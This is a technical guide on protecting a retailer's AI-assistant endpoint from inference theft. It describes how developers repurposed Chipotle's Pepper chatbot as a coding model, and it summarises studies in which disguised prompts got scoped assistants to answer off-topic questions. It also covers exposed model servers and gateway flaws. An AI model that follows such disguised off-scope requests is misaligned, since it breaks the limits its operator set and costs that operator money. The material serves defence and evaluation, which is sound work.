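Developers object that this prevents one company's software from working with another's. One compares OpenClaw to an independent email program that reads Gmail. In *Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity for Open Source CLI Users*, a paying customer complains that Google allows its official extensions but blocks open-source tools that use the same login method, and that neither the terms nor the advertising made this clear.

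The complaint about notice is the stronger one. Google conceded that some customers were unaware of the rule, and both companies had to restore accounts. The comparison with email is weaker, because reading a message costs Google almost nothing, while an agent running overnight uses expensive computing. Both companies also let independent tools use their models through an API key, so developers mainly lose the subscription price. That loss can be large, since a user on Google's forum puts Antigravity's discount at 60 to 90% compared with Google Cloud's prices for similar models. The restriction is not inevitable, however. OpenAI cooperated when OpenCode responded to Anthropic's block by adding support for ChatGPT subscriptions.

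The retailer would face a smaller version of this dispute if it blocked a shopper's accessibility software or shopping agent. It should publish its rule before enforcing it. When a request breaks the rule, the retailer should first refuse that request and clearly explain why. If it has to suspend someone, it should suspend only their use of the assistant, so that a mistake doesn't cut them off from their orders.

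Checking the client cannot detect every use by an outside program. *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI (agy --print) from a third-party developer tool acceptable*, another thread on Google's forum, describes a developer's desktop program that starts Google's signed client, passes it a prompt and reads the output. The client handles its own login, and the developer's program never touches the token. A check on the client would pass because the official client does send the request. Google can decide whether its terms allow this, but to enforce a ban it would have to look at how the account behaves.

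## Fixing the task on the server

Some unwanted requests will get past the proxy even if it checks both the account and the app. For example, a shopper can type a programming question into the genuine app. The retailer can make such requests less useful by limiting what a caller can ask for.

An endpoint is worth more to a reseller when the caller controls more of the request, because the reseller's customers want a model that will do any task. Vercel considers playgrounds, the pages where developers try out models, the most dangerous kind of endpoint. The caller there controls the prompt, the model and often the settings. Support assistants are less exposed if their instructions stay on the server, but Vercel says attackers can bypass those instructions cheaply enough to make resale viable.

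### Four request designs

The table ranks four designs from most to least useful to an outsider.

| Design | What the caller sends | What an outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Open relay | The whole conversation, the model's name and its settings | The same service as a paying customer of the provider |
| Free text with fixed instructions | A question, to which the server adds its own instructions | A general-purpose model, if the caller can get round the instructions |
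| Named template | The name of a task and values for its fields, such as an order number | That task only, as long as no field accepts free text |
| Fixed menu | A choice from a list | The answers on the list |

An open relay, which forwards any prompt to the model, is also the easiest endpoint to resell, because a reseller's adapter has almost nothing to translate. If users can only choose from a fixed menu of requests, the retailer can write many of the answers in advance. Sending those answers doesn't require running a model, so they offer no inference to steal.

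Giving a feature a narrow name doesn't limit what users can do with it. In early 2025, the social network Rednote added a translation feature based on a language model, and users got it to do other tasks.

### How Chipotle's assistant became a coding tool

Pepper, Chipotle's customer-support assistant, accepted free text, and in March 2026 people discovered that it would write computer programs. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported on 24 March that Chipotle had already stopped customers from having off-topic conversations with it. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, was still answering off-topic questions at that time.

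By early June, developers had connected Pepper to a coding tool. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat feature communicated with its server and built an interface that needed no API key. Rob Dezendorf then built Pepper into a copy of OpenCode and published it as Chipotlai Max. The project page explained how to do the same with other companies' assistants, including those of Lowe's and Sephora.

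The project showed that a coding tool can use a support assistant as its model without anyone stealing a key. It is weaker evidence of the likely losses, because the page's 824 GitHub stars measure attention rather than use, and the published accounts don't include what the traffic cost Chipotle.

Chipotle quickly changed its product to block the project, but Gizmodo doesn't explain how. *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quotes the project page as saying Pepper was "still live", but Dezendorf may have written that before the change. It is also unclear why the March fix didn't prevent the project. The fix may have covered only the chat window, or been an extra instruction that callers could get round.

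The law may not protect the retailer much in a similar case. Lawyers told Gizmodo that using a free public chatbot this way probably doesn't break the main American computer-crime law. Chipotle could sue for breach of its terms of use, but would struggle to prove its losses. One law professor saw more legal risk in Dezendorf's invitation to copy the method, because it is evidence of intent.

None of these accounts quotes Pepper's system prompt, the instructions that a server adds to each conversation. Even a clear rule against programming questions would not have reliably blocked them. The model receives the system prompt and the caller's question as one sequence of text, with markers to separate them, and generates an answer from all of it. No other program checks whether the question is allowed. A refusal therefore depends on how strongly the instructions influence the model, and a caller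 can keep rewording the question until the model answers.

### How well instructions confine a model

*Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested how far popular AI apps stray from their purpose. The study, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2026, took the 50 most popular apps from each of four platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Coze, Poe and Baidu's AgentBuilder. One app was no longer available, which left 199.

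The researchers sorted apps into 20 categories, such as education and news, and prepared ten test questions for each. They then gave each app questions from other categories and general questions, such as how many seasons a year has. A language model judged whether the app had completed each task, and human reviewers agreed with it in 283 of 300 sampled cases.

Of the 199 apps, 144 (72%) completed tasks from at least 15 categories. The proportion ranged from just over half on the most resistant platform to 49 of 50 on the GPT Store. In a separate test, 178 apps (89%) completed at least one malicious task, 17 of them without any special wording. The paper's abstract applies the 89% to both kinds of failure, but 72% is the relevant figure for inference theft.

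Many developers never wrote any restrictions, so even the 72% doesn't measure how often restrictions fail. The researchers scored 11,176 published prompts from AgentBuilder and found that 43% set no limits on what the app should do.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers built pairs of apps on all four platforms, one with an unrestricted prompt and one with the same prompt plus explicit limits. The limits reduced the number of off-topic tasks the apps completed by 5.3% to 80%, depending on the platform and model. In the best case, an AgentBuilder app went from completing 15 of 21 types of off-topic task to 3. A good system prompt is therefore worth writing, but the retailer can't assume it will work equally well after a change of model.

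The apps that best resisted reuse had fixed tasks rather than relying on instructions to the model. One ran an IQ test with ten set questions, and another produced an image whatever the user typed. Apps that relied on the model to check the topic were easy to get around. One travel app answered only questions that mentioned self-driving tours, so a caller could presumably get a programming question answered by adding a road trip to it.

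*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models answer off-topic questions and how often they refuse legitimate ones. It used system prompts written for 21 assistants, such as one that books medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't do, and included examples and defences against manipulation.

Each assistant received 50 legitimate questions and 3,351 off-topic exam questions in English. A model also disguised the exam questions to suit each assistant. For example, the appointment assistant refused to convert "8 and 2 over 4" to an improper fraction, but converted it when the question described the number as a patient's transaction in a compliance audit.

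| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The difference between large and small models is still a concern for the retailer, because its assistant uses a small, cheap one. Each of the three small models in the table did badly on at least one measure. GPT-4o mini refused most off-topic questions but also 35% of legitimate ones. At that rate, it would refuse about 21,000 of the retailer's 60,000 questions a day.

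High scores on this test don't guarantee that a model will stay on task, either. The researchers used a further disguise, which they kept secret, to get ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer programming questions outside their assigned roles.

Adding a reminder after each question can help the model refuse disguised questions, but the effect on legitimate ones varies by model. One reminder told the model to forget the text above it, focus on the system prompt and then respond appropriately. With Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, this raised refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85% and barely changed the acceptance of legitimate ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it raised refusals from 37% to 94% but cut the acceptance of legitimate questions from 97% to 57%.

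### The retailer's request before and after

An analyst quoted by CX Foundation advises companies to enforce an assistant's scope in the product as well as in the prompt. For the retailer, this means removing fields from the request. Suppose the first version of its proxy is an open relay, and the app sends this:

```
{
  "model": "small-chat-model",
  "instructions": "Answer only questions about deliveries and returns.",
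  "history": ["(earlier questions and answers)"],
  "tools": ["order_lookup", "web_search"],
  "max_output": 4000,
  "question": "Where is my parcel?"
}
```

A caller can replace any of these values. In the new version, a shopper who taps "Where is my parcel?" sends only the name of a task and an order number:

```
{
  "task": "parcel_status",
  "order": "R-20931"
}
```

Shoppers can still type a question that the buttons don't cover:

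```
{
  "task": "other_question",
  "conversation": "c-5518",
  "question": "Can my neighbour return this for me?"
}
```

The server now controls everything else:

| Field | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| `model` | Disappears. The server chooses the model for each task. |
| `instructions` | Disappears. The server adds them. |
| `history` | Disappears. The server stores it and finds it by conversation number. |
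| `tools` | Disappears. The server allows only the tools that the task needs. |
| `max_output` | Disappears. The server sets a limit of 300 model tokens. |
| `question` | Disappears from button requests. Typed questions can have up to 500 characters. |

The proxy should build its request to the provider from scratch and reject any request that contains unexpected fields. If it copies the caller's request and only fills in missing fields, an outsider can add a `model` field and choose which model runs.

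Storing the history on the server prevents callers from inventing earlier answers in which the assistant agreed to write programs. The proxy should check that the conversation belongs to the signed-in shopper. It should also leave off-topic exchanges out of the stored history, because one off-topic answer can make the next more likely. Lei and colleagues found that Llama 3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered one disguised off-topic question. The refusal rate fell by 29 percentage points for Phi-4 and 19 for Qwen-3, and barely changed for Gemma 3 and Mistral.

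The tools need the same attention as the text. Zhang and colleagues found that apps on the GPT Store were better at off-topic image and weather tasks because the platform gives apps image generation and web search by default. On AgentBuilder, 117 of the 258 apps with a map tool had no use for it.

Length limits make typed questions much less useful to a coding tool, since its prompts and answers are long. A limit of 300 model tokens allows an answer of about 200 English words. A caller can ask the model to continue, but this takes another request and uses more of the account's allowance. The server should also limit how much conversation history it adds to each prompt, or a caller could build a long prompt from many short messages.

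### Templates in Firebase

Developers who use Gemini through Firebase AI Logic can keep these settings on Google's servers without running their own proxy. They store the instructions, model, settings and tool definitions in a Firebase server prompt template, and the app sends the template's name and the values for its fields. Developers can then change the instructions or the model without releasing a new version of the app, which also helps them respond to abuse.

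A template can still give callers too much control, because a field of type "string" accepts any text. One of Firebase's examples inserts a customer's name into the prompt, and a caller could enter a paragraph of instructions instead. Where possible, the retailer should use fields that accept only a number, a fixed pattern or an item from a list. Firebase's chat templates also take the conversation history from the app, so they are closer to free text with fixed instructions than to a restricted template.

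Templates don't restrict apps that can bypass them, and Firebase AI Logic also lets apps send their own prompts. The retailer therefore needs a template-only mode, in which the server refuses any request that doesn't name an approved template. The retailer should test this by sending an ordinary prompt with valid app credentials and checking that the server refuses it.

### Refusing off-topic questions cheaply

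Before passing a typed question to the main model, the proxy can run a cheap classifier, a small program or model that decides whether the question concerns deliveries or returns. Willis recommends this in *Inference Theft* because the expensive model then runs only after cheaper checks have passed. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails is a ready-made version that can block topics the developer lists.

A caller can disguise a question to fool the classifier too. But if the classifier can output only "yes" or "no", fooling it gains the caller nothing unless the same wording also works on the main model.

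If each check costs 0.02 cents, an illustrative price, checking all 60,000 daily questions would cost $12. Each refusal saves half a cent, so the classifier pays for itself once it refuses 4% of questions. It may not refuse that many on a normal day, but it would limit the cost of a surge. If traffic rose tenfold, as it did at Vercel, 540,000 off-topic questions would cost the retailer $2,700 a day. A classifier that caught 90% of them would reduce this to $270, plus $120 for the checks. The 90% is also an assumption, and Willis gives no measurements, so the retailer would have to test the classifier on its own traffic.

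The proxy can also check answers, for example by blocking any that contain program code. The retailer still pays for a blocked answer, but the caller gets nothing useful. The proxy has to hold back the text until it has checked it, so the application can't show the answer as the model generates it.

Wrong refusals can cost more than the stolen inference. If the classifier wrongly refuses 1% of 60,000 legitimate questions a day, 600 shoppers get no answer. If one in ten contacts the retailer's staff, at an assumed $5 each, the retailer pays $300 a day, as much as it spends on the model. The classifier is especially likely to misjudge short follow-up questions such as "What about the blue one?", so it should also receive the previous exchange. When it refuses a question, the app should show the menu and a way to reach a person.

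A menu alone would remove most of the risk, but it couldn't help a shopper whose courier left the parcel with a neighbour who has since moved away. The retailer should use buttons and templates for common requests, keep typed questions for the rest, and apply the classifier and length limits to those questions. If most shoppers use the buttons, the retailer can also limit each account to a few typed questions a day without inconveniencing many people.

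## Closing the endpoint to other services

The nightly report job and the staff's order tool can reach the assistant without imitating the shopping app. They run on the retailer's own network under its own accounts, and developers often apply fewer checks to such programs than to the public. An intruder who takes over either program gets the same access.

### Trust in the internal network

Suppose the proxy requires a token from shoppers but accepts any request from an internal network address. The developers added this exception so that a monitoring program could check every minute that the assistant was running. The report job can now call the assistant without a credential. The proxy's log shows the mistake as successful requests from internal addresses with no account attached. The retailer should remove the exception and give the monitoring program its own credential, valid only for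 a status check.

A shared service account causes a similar problem. If the front-end website, the report job and the staff tool all run under one account called "retail-backend", a rule that admits the website also admits the other two. All three appear in the log under the same name, so a burst of calls when the nightly job runs may be the only clue to which program made them. The retailer can find shared accounts by listing the programs that use each account, and can then give each program its own.

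### The staff tool's token

A token made for one service can also work at another. Suppose the programmer who maintains the staff tool adds a button that drafts replies to customers' delivery questions. An employee who uses the tool already holds a token from the retailer's login service. Decoded, its claims look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "sub": "staff-208",
  "aud": "order-lookup",
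  "scope": "orders.read",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

The programmer has the button send this token to the assistant's endpoint with the customer's question. The proxy handles the request as follows:

1. It verifies the signature, which is valid because the same login service signs tokens for shoppers and staff.
2. It confirms the issuer and finds that the token hasn't expired.
3. It ignores `aud` and `scope`, because the developers never told their JWT library which values to expect.
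4. It looks for a shopper called "staff-208", finds none, and applies the allowance for new customers.
5. It attaches the provider key and calls the model.

A topic classifier would also let the question through, because it is about a delivery. Even without an attacker or a forged credential, 300 employees who each draft 100 replies a day would make 30,000 extra calls and add $150 to the assistant's daily bill of $300.

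The mistake also puts the order system at risk, because the proxy now receives tokens that grant read access to customers' orders. Anyone who finds one in the proxy's log can present it to the order system, which will accept it because the token's audience is correct.

RFC 8725, a 2020 set of security rules for JWTs by Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, requires an issuer that serves several applications to name an audience in its tokens. Each application must refuse a token whose audience is missing or belongs to another application. The retailer can test for this fault by sending the assistant a valid token made for the order tool. If the token isn't refused, the proxy isn't checking the audience.

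### What each further control adds

The audience check rejects the staff tool's token, but not a shopper's token that an intruder has copied from a log and presents from inside the network. The retailer can guard against this by allowing only the front-end website server to connect to the proxy. Shoppers' requests reach the proxy through that server, so no other program needs a connection.

The proxy may already use workload identity with its model provider, and the same method works between the retailer's own programs. The platform that runs each program confirms that program's identity, so the proxy can tell the front end from the report job without a password that someone could copy into another program.

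Mutual TLS ties the calling service's name to the connection, so a copied token is no longer enough to connect. The front end also confirms that it has reached the real proxy. A company's own servers can get and renew the certificates automatically.

A valid certificate shows who is calling, and every program in the company may have one. If the proxy accepts any certificate from the company's issuer, the report job can still get in. The retailer therefore needs an allow rule for this particular service:

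```
ALLOW a request only if
    calling program  = web-front-end
    operation        = ask the assistant
    token audience   = help-assistant

OTHERWISE refuse
```

A network rule, set in a firewall or in the cloud platform, lets only the front end's machines open a connection to the proxy. It is less precise than the allow rule because it checks only addresses, so a report job moved onto a front-end machine would get through. But it applies before any of the proxy's code runs, so a bug in the proxy's login check doesn't disable it.

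The retailer might decide that staff should have their reply button after all. Token exchange, which RFC 8693 defines, lets the staff tool ask for a suitable token. The tool sends the employee's token to the login service and names the assistant as the new audience. If the login service's policy permits the exchange, it returns a token like this one, with an expiry five minutes before the original's:

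```
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "sub": "staff-208",
  "act": { "sub": "staff-tool" },
  "aud": "help-assistant",
  "scope": "assistant.draft_reply",
  "exp": 1796471700
}
```

The `act` claim identifies the program acting for the employee. The proxy can record both the employee and the program and charge the call to the staff tool's budget, and it never receives the token that gives access to the order system. RFC 8693 also permits exchanges that omit `act`, so the retailer should require it. The standard lets the login service decide who may exchange which tokens. If that service grants every request, any internal program can get a token with the right audience. The retailer would also need to add the staff tool to the allow rule and the network rule.

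Before the retailer makes that exception, the controls have these effects:

| Request | First control to refuse it |
|---|---|
| The report job connects directly to the proxy without a token. | Network rule |
| The staff tool sends an order-lookup token through the public website. | Audience check |
| The report job runs on a front-end machine and presents its own certificate. | Allow rule |
| An intruder on the report job's machine sends a shopper's stolen token directly to the proxy. | Network rule |
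| The same intruder sends the stolen token through the public website. | None; the token's expiry and the account's limits apply |

### Services that fetch addresses for strangers

An outsider can sometimes get a permitted program to make the request for them, which is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Suppose the front end downloads any web page that a shopper links to in a product review, so it can show a preview. If someone pastes an internal address, the front end connects to it from inside the network, with its own certificate.

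The most valuable target is often the cloud platform's metadata address, where a machine gets its own credentials. Anyone who steals the proxy's credentials from that address could run models under the proxy's workload identity.

*OllamaDrama* recorded attempts of this kind, in which callers told a decoy model server to download a model from an internal address, such as the metadata service or another port on the same machine. These were only 10 of 3,832 download requests. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes a separate campaign in which attackers used download addresses to make AI servers connect to the attackers' own systems and so confirm that the servers responded.

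Outgoing connections from a public-facing server to the metadata address or to unfamiliar internal addresses are a sign of this fault. The retailer should run the preview feature on a machine that has no route to internal services and no useful credentials. The code should check the IP address behind each link before connecting and after every redirect, because a harmless-looking name can lead to an internal machine. The proxy's token check still helps, since a link preview doesn't normally attach a shopper's token.

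### Browser rules that other programs ignore

A developer can also mistake cross-origin rules for access control. If the retailer configures the proxy to permit only its own website as an origin, a test from a page on another site produces a browser error, and the endpoint appears closed. The report job can still send the same request, because the browser enforces the rule and the report job does not use a browser.

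Even a browser sends some kinds of request from another site's page and only then blocks the page from reading the reply, so the retailer still pays for the answer. The retailer can check whether the endpoint is open by repeating the request from a command-line program without a token. If an answer comes back, the endpoint needs a login check.

These rules do protect a model program on a developer's laptop from malicious websites, but a flaw in Gradio, a toolkit for building demonstration apps, broke that protection. Fishbein's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes how, until version 4.44.0, a malicious website could reach a Gradio server on a visitor's computer while the visitor was logged in. A server that accepts connections only from its own machine may therefore still need a login.

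### Model servers that start without a login

Suppose the retailer runs its topic classifier on its own hardware with Ollama, a free program for running open models. According to Ollama's FAQ, the program listens by default on 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. Local access requires no authentication, according to Ollama's documentation. These defaults are reasonable while the proxy and the classifier share a machine.

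A developer who moves the proxy to another machine or a separate container reconnects it by changing the `OLLAMA_HOST` setting so that Ollama accepts outside connections. This doesn't add a login, so if the machine has a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can run its models. Once the owner has signed in, Ollama can also forward requests to larger models in Ollama's cloud, so a stranger may be able to use up the owner's cloud allowance too.

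The retailer should keep the default address where it can. Otherwise, it should put a web server that requires a credential in front of Ollama and use a firewall to block every other route. The sample configuration for the Nginx web server in Ollama's FAQ only forwards requests, so a developer who copies it without adding a credential check makes the model available to anyone who can reach Nginx. A team that needs only local models can turn off the cloud feature by setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1`.

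vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, also starts without a login unless the operator supplies a key. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* gives the default host as "None". Server programs usually treat an empty host setting as permission to listen on every network connection, so the operator should name an address explicitly.

According to vLLM's security documentation, an API key protects only paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`, leaving many other sensitive operations on the server unprotected. Red Hat tells operators to confirm that a request with no key returns code 401 and one with a wrong key returns 403, but a server can pass both tests on a protected path while accepting requests without a key on other paths. The retailer should therefore put a proxy in front of vLLM that forwards only the path the application uses, then check that the proxy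 blocks a request to a different path.

### How many model servers are exposed

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 10,000 to 175,000, largely because researchers counted different things.

The most detailed academic count is in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026). The team searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for 15 kinds of AI software and found 320,102 listings in April 2025, of which 155,423 were for Ollama. They then sent requests without credentials to every listed Ollama server, and only 22,831 (14.7%) gave a meaningful response. The abstract's figure of over 35% comes from a sample of 877 servers and includes generic replies that the team later excluded.

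Security companies have made their own counts. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 293 days of scanning with Censys, a company that maps the internet. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) and Censys' *Ollama Drama* each give a one-time count.

| Source | What it counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | Different servers seen over 293 days | 175,108 |
| Hou, Han and colleagues | Search-engine listings, April 2025 | 155,423 |
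| Xu and colleagues, quoted in *OllamaDrama* | Different addresses seen over 362 days | 152,137 |
| Hou, Han and colleagues | Listed servers that responded without a login | 22,831 |
| Shodan search engine, quoted in *OllamaDrama* | Listings in 2026 | Nearly 20,000 |
| LeakIX | Servers open without a login, February 2026 | 12,269 |
| Censys | Servers identified with high confidence | 10,600 |

The totals above 150,000 include many servers that were online only briefly. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its servers exactly once, and 23,000 persistent servers accounted for most of its observations. The four lower figures, between about 10,000 and 23,000, are better estimates of how many servers a stranger can reach at a given moment.

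Fewer of these servers will run a model for an outsider. In the full probe by Hou, Han and colleagues, only 0.19% of the listed Ollama servers responded to a request for text. This figure may be too low, because the request must name a model installed on the server, and even an open server rejects a request that names any other model. About 1,500 of Censys's 10,600 servers (14%) answered at least one of two simple prompts.

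Hou, Han and colleagues also state that Ollama exposes its interface to the public by default, but Ollama's documentation and SentinelLABS both contradict this. Most exposed servers therefore became reachable after someone changed a setting or redirected traffic to them. To fix an exposed server, a company can look for that change in its own configuration files.

### What strangers do with an open server

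*OllamaDrama* describes four decoys that imitated Ollama but had no model behind them. Two ran in a commercial cloud and two on a university network, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Over those 84 days, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 network addresses.

About 79% of the requests were only for the software version or the list of available models. Another 19%, or 56,063, were to run a model, but more than half of those were arithmetic problems such as 7 times 8, which callers probably used to check whether a real model was there. About 9,600 of the requests to run a model specified one of Ollama's cloud models, which would have cost the owner of a real, signed-in server more than electricity.

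Some callers also told the model to pretend to be a more capable one. They may have been reselling a small stolen model as an expensive one, though the decoys couldn't show where the answers were going.

The study is good evidence that strangers find open servers and test them. It is much weaker evidence of how heavily they would use a working one, because a caller who wanted real work would soon notice the decoys' canned replies. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, so a blocklist built at one server would miss most visitors to the next.

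Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, reported more commercial activity. Over about 36 days, its decoys recorded the 35,000 attack sessions that Techzine described. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes three linked operations: bots that scan for open servers, a group that tests what the bots find, and a marketplace that sells access to more than 30 model providers. The tests came two to eight hours after public scans, on average.

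Not all 35,000 sessions belong to the resale business. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from what Cohen and Fogel consider a separate group, which was looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to files, databases and other tools. The report is therefore better evidence of constant probing than of the size of the resale business.

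The marketplace sold access at 40 to 60% of the official price, well above the 5 to 10% that Vercel assumes. At those rates, a reseller would get 0.2 to 0.3 cents for one of the retailer's half-cent answers. A bot check every five minutes, which adds 0.033 cents to each call in the example, would no longer make resale unprofitable, but a check that costs the reseller one cent on every request would.

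### Forgotten test servers

Cohen and Fogel list test systems with public addresses among the targets. Such systems often start as a shortcut. Suppose a developer at the retailer copies the proxy to a temporary server, turns off the login to make testing easier, and gives a supplier the address. The project ends, but the server keeps running with a working provider key, and nobody reads its log.

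Censys found more than a quarter of exposed Ollama servers on ports other than the default, so an unusual port number won't hide an exposed server, and the retailer's own scans also need to cover every port. Other signs of such a server are a machine on the cloud bill that no team recognises and model use in the testing project when nobody is testing.

The retailer should give every test server an owner and an automatic shutdown date. Test servers should be on a private network and use the same login check as the live proxy. Their provider key should come from the retailer's testing project, with a low spending limit.

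Some exposed servers hold keys for several providers. Fishbein, whose employer Intezer sells security software, scanned about 4,500 machines and found gateways that listed their models to anyone who asked, including one that listed 35. Fishbein treats each list as proof that the provider keys behind it worked, but a gateway can compile the list from its own settings whether or not the keys work. It is therefore unclear from the scan how many gateways would have run a model at the owner's expense.

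### When the gateway's own login check fails

A flaw in a shared gateway like PayPal's can affect every application that uses it. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, had such a flaw in the code that checks callers' keys (CVE-2026-42208).

When a request arrives, LiteLLM looks up the caller's key in a database. The affected versions inserted the caller's text directly into the database query, so a caller could send database commands in place of a key and the database might run them, an attack called SQL injection. The caller needed no valid key because the flaw was in the step that checks keys.

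GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) warns that an attacker could read and possibly change the gateway's database, and could gain access to the credentials the gateway manages. OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer, are more cautious in *Security Update*, where they say the practical effect depends on who can reach the gateway, what its database contains and what the database account may do. They don't mention any attacks that used the flaw.

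It affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. LiteLLM released a fix before the advisory appeared on 24 April 2026, and Dholakia and Jaffer recommend version 1.83.10-stable. They also advise reviewing the database's query history and replacing the provider keys if outsiders could reach an affected gateway, because someone may already have copied the keys.

A network rule would have helped here, because only machines on its list could have sent the malicious request. Stronger application keys would not have prevented the attack. An IP allowlist at the provider would have stopped a thief from using the stolen keys elsewhere. If the gateway had used workload identity to get short-lived provider tokens, its database would have had no long-lived provider keys to steal.

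The retailer has only three programs that might use models, so it could give each its own small proxy and provider credential. A flaw in one proxy would then expose only that proxy's credential, though the team would have three proxies to update. A company with hundreds of programs can't easily do this, but it can run separate gateways for its most sensitive applications and keep all the gateways off the public internet.

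## Setting rate limits and spending caps against resale

A reseller with a valid account and the genuine app can automate a question about a parcel and pass every check described so far, just as a shopper would. But a reseller needs thousands of calls a day, while a shopper needs three or four. If the retailer limits each caller's usage, an account may be worth too little to resell but still allow enough calls for a shopper.

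### How a token bucket works

The usual way to limit requests is the token bucket algorithm, which Anthropic's API uses, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. The bucket's tokens are called "permits" here to distinguish them from model tokens and access tokens. The proxy keeps a bucket for each account and adds r permits a minute until the bucket holds its maximum, B. Each question uses one permit, and the proxy refuses questions while the bucket is empty.

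A caller starts with at most B permits and gains at most r × t more in t minutes, which gives a firm upper bound:

```
maximum requests in t minutes = B + r × t
```

With B = 10 and r = 6, the maximum in an hour is 10 + 6 × 60 = 370 requests. A shopper can ask ten questions in quick succession and then one every ten seconds. The initial ten requests raise the maximum cost of a stolen one-hour token from $1.80 to $1.85.

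A simpler limiter counts requests and resets the count every minute. If the limit is six, a script can send six requests just before the reset and six just after. A token bucket has no reset to exploit, and the retailer can set the maximum burst size and the long-run rate separately.

Over a day, though, the same bucket allows 8,650 requests, worth $43.25. No shopper needs that many, so the retailer also needs a daily limit for each account.

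### Counting text as well as requests

A request limit controls cost only if requests are similar in size. Suppose a shopper's question and its answer use 1,000 model tokens, and a coding tool's request uses 200,000. If cost is proportional to tokens, and the shopper's request costs half a cent, the coding request costs $1, so 370 coding requests cost $370 instead of $1.85. The assistant's length limits already block requests that large, but a staff tool that summarises long documents needs looser limits.

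The retailer can fill the bucket with model tokens instead of permits, but the proxy doesn't know how long an answer will be until the model has finished it. If the proxy waits until then to subtract anything, a script can send 100 requests at once and all of them will pass, because none has yet reduced the balance. The solution is to reserve an estimate before the call and settle the difference afterwards:

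1. An account has 5,000 model tokens available. A question arrives with 1,500 tokens of input, including the retailer's instructions, and a limit of 300 on the answer.
2. The proxy reserves 1,800 tokens, which leaves 3,200, and calls the model.
3. A second question of the same size arrives before the first answer is ready. The proxy reserves another 1,800, which leaves 1,400.
4. A third question arrives. The proxy refuses it because 1,400 is too little.
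5. The first answer takes only 120 tokens, so the proxy returns the unused 180 to the account.

The proxy must check the balance and subtract the reservation in a single operation. Otherwise it can reserve the same 5,000 tokens for two simultaneous requests.

According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, the service deducts the input tokens and the maximum output tokens from the quota at the start of a request, adjusts the deduction as the model generates output, and then returns any unused tokens. Databricks, which also hosts models, reserves output tokens and corrects the count later.

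Reserving too many tokens for a request causes needless refusals. In an example on AWS re:Post, Amazon's support forum, a developer sets no output limit for a Claude Sonnet model. Bedrock then reserves 65,000 tokens for a request with 1,000 tokens of input, though the answer uses only 100. The assistant's limit of 300 tokens per answer therefore saves capacity as well as money.

Anthropic avoids the problem by counting output only as the model produces it, whatever maximum the customer sets. However, this lets many long answers start before much of their output has been counted. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, one of Bedrock's endpoints handles this by cutting an answer off when the output quota runs out. A shopper would then see half a sentence, so the retailer should reserve quota for each answer before it starts.

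An application that uses several models should measure use in dollars, since a thousand model tokens can cost far more on one model than on another. Google does this for the Gemini API, limiting some customers to $10 of use in any ten minutes and larger ones to $200. The retailer spends $9,000 a month, or about $2 in an average ten minutes. Its monthly spending would put it in the larger group, where a thief could spend up to $1,200 an hour without exceeding the limit.

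### Choosing what to count

The proxy has to attach each count to something, and an attacker will try to obtain more of whatever it is.

| Unit | What it limits well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | A single script on one machine | Attackers rent many addresses; many shoppers can share one |
| Device | Several accounts on one phone or browser | Software can forge a browser's characteristics |
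| Account | Ordinary overuse and stolen tokens | Attackers register many accounts |
| Credential | Use of one stolen copy | The caller requests a new credential |
| Application | Use by the report job or the staff tool | All shoppers count as one caller |
| Whole endpoint | Total cost, whoever is calling | Attackers use up capacity that shoppers need |

The April 2026 attack on Vercel's documentation chat is a clear case of rate limits per IP address failing. The attackers sent up to 1,300 requests a minute through residential proxies, which are home internet connections that attackers rent to hide their own addresses. Vercel says the addresses gave it no useful basis for limiting requests.

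Vercel hasn't published the number of addresses, but if the peak were spread over 1,300 of them, each would send one request a minute, which is less often than a shopper asking a follow-up question. With a limit of six requests a minute per address, 217 addresses would be enough to reach the same peak. The retailer can't set the limit much lower, because a mobile network or an office may put hundreds of customers behind one address.

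Vercel stopped the attack with its own bot check, which blocked more than 10,000 requests in the first few minutes. Vercel says traffic was back to normal within 24 hours. This is evidence that address limits weren't enough on that endpoint, though it comes from Vercel, which sells the bot check.

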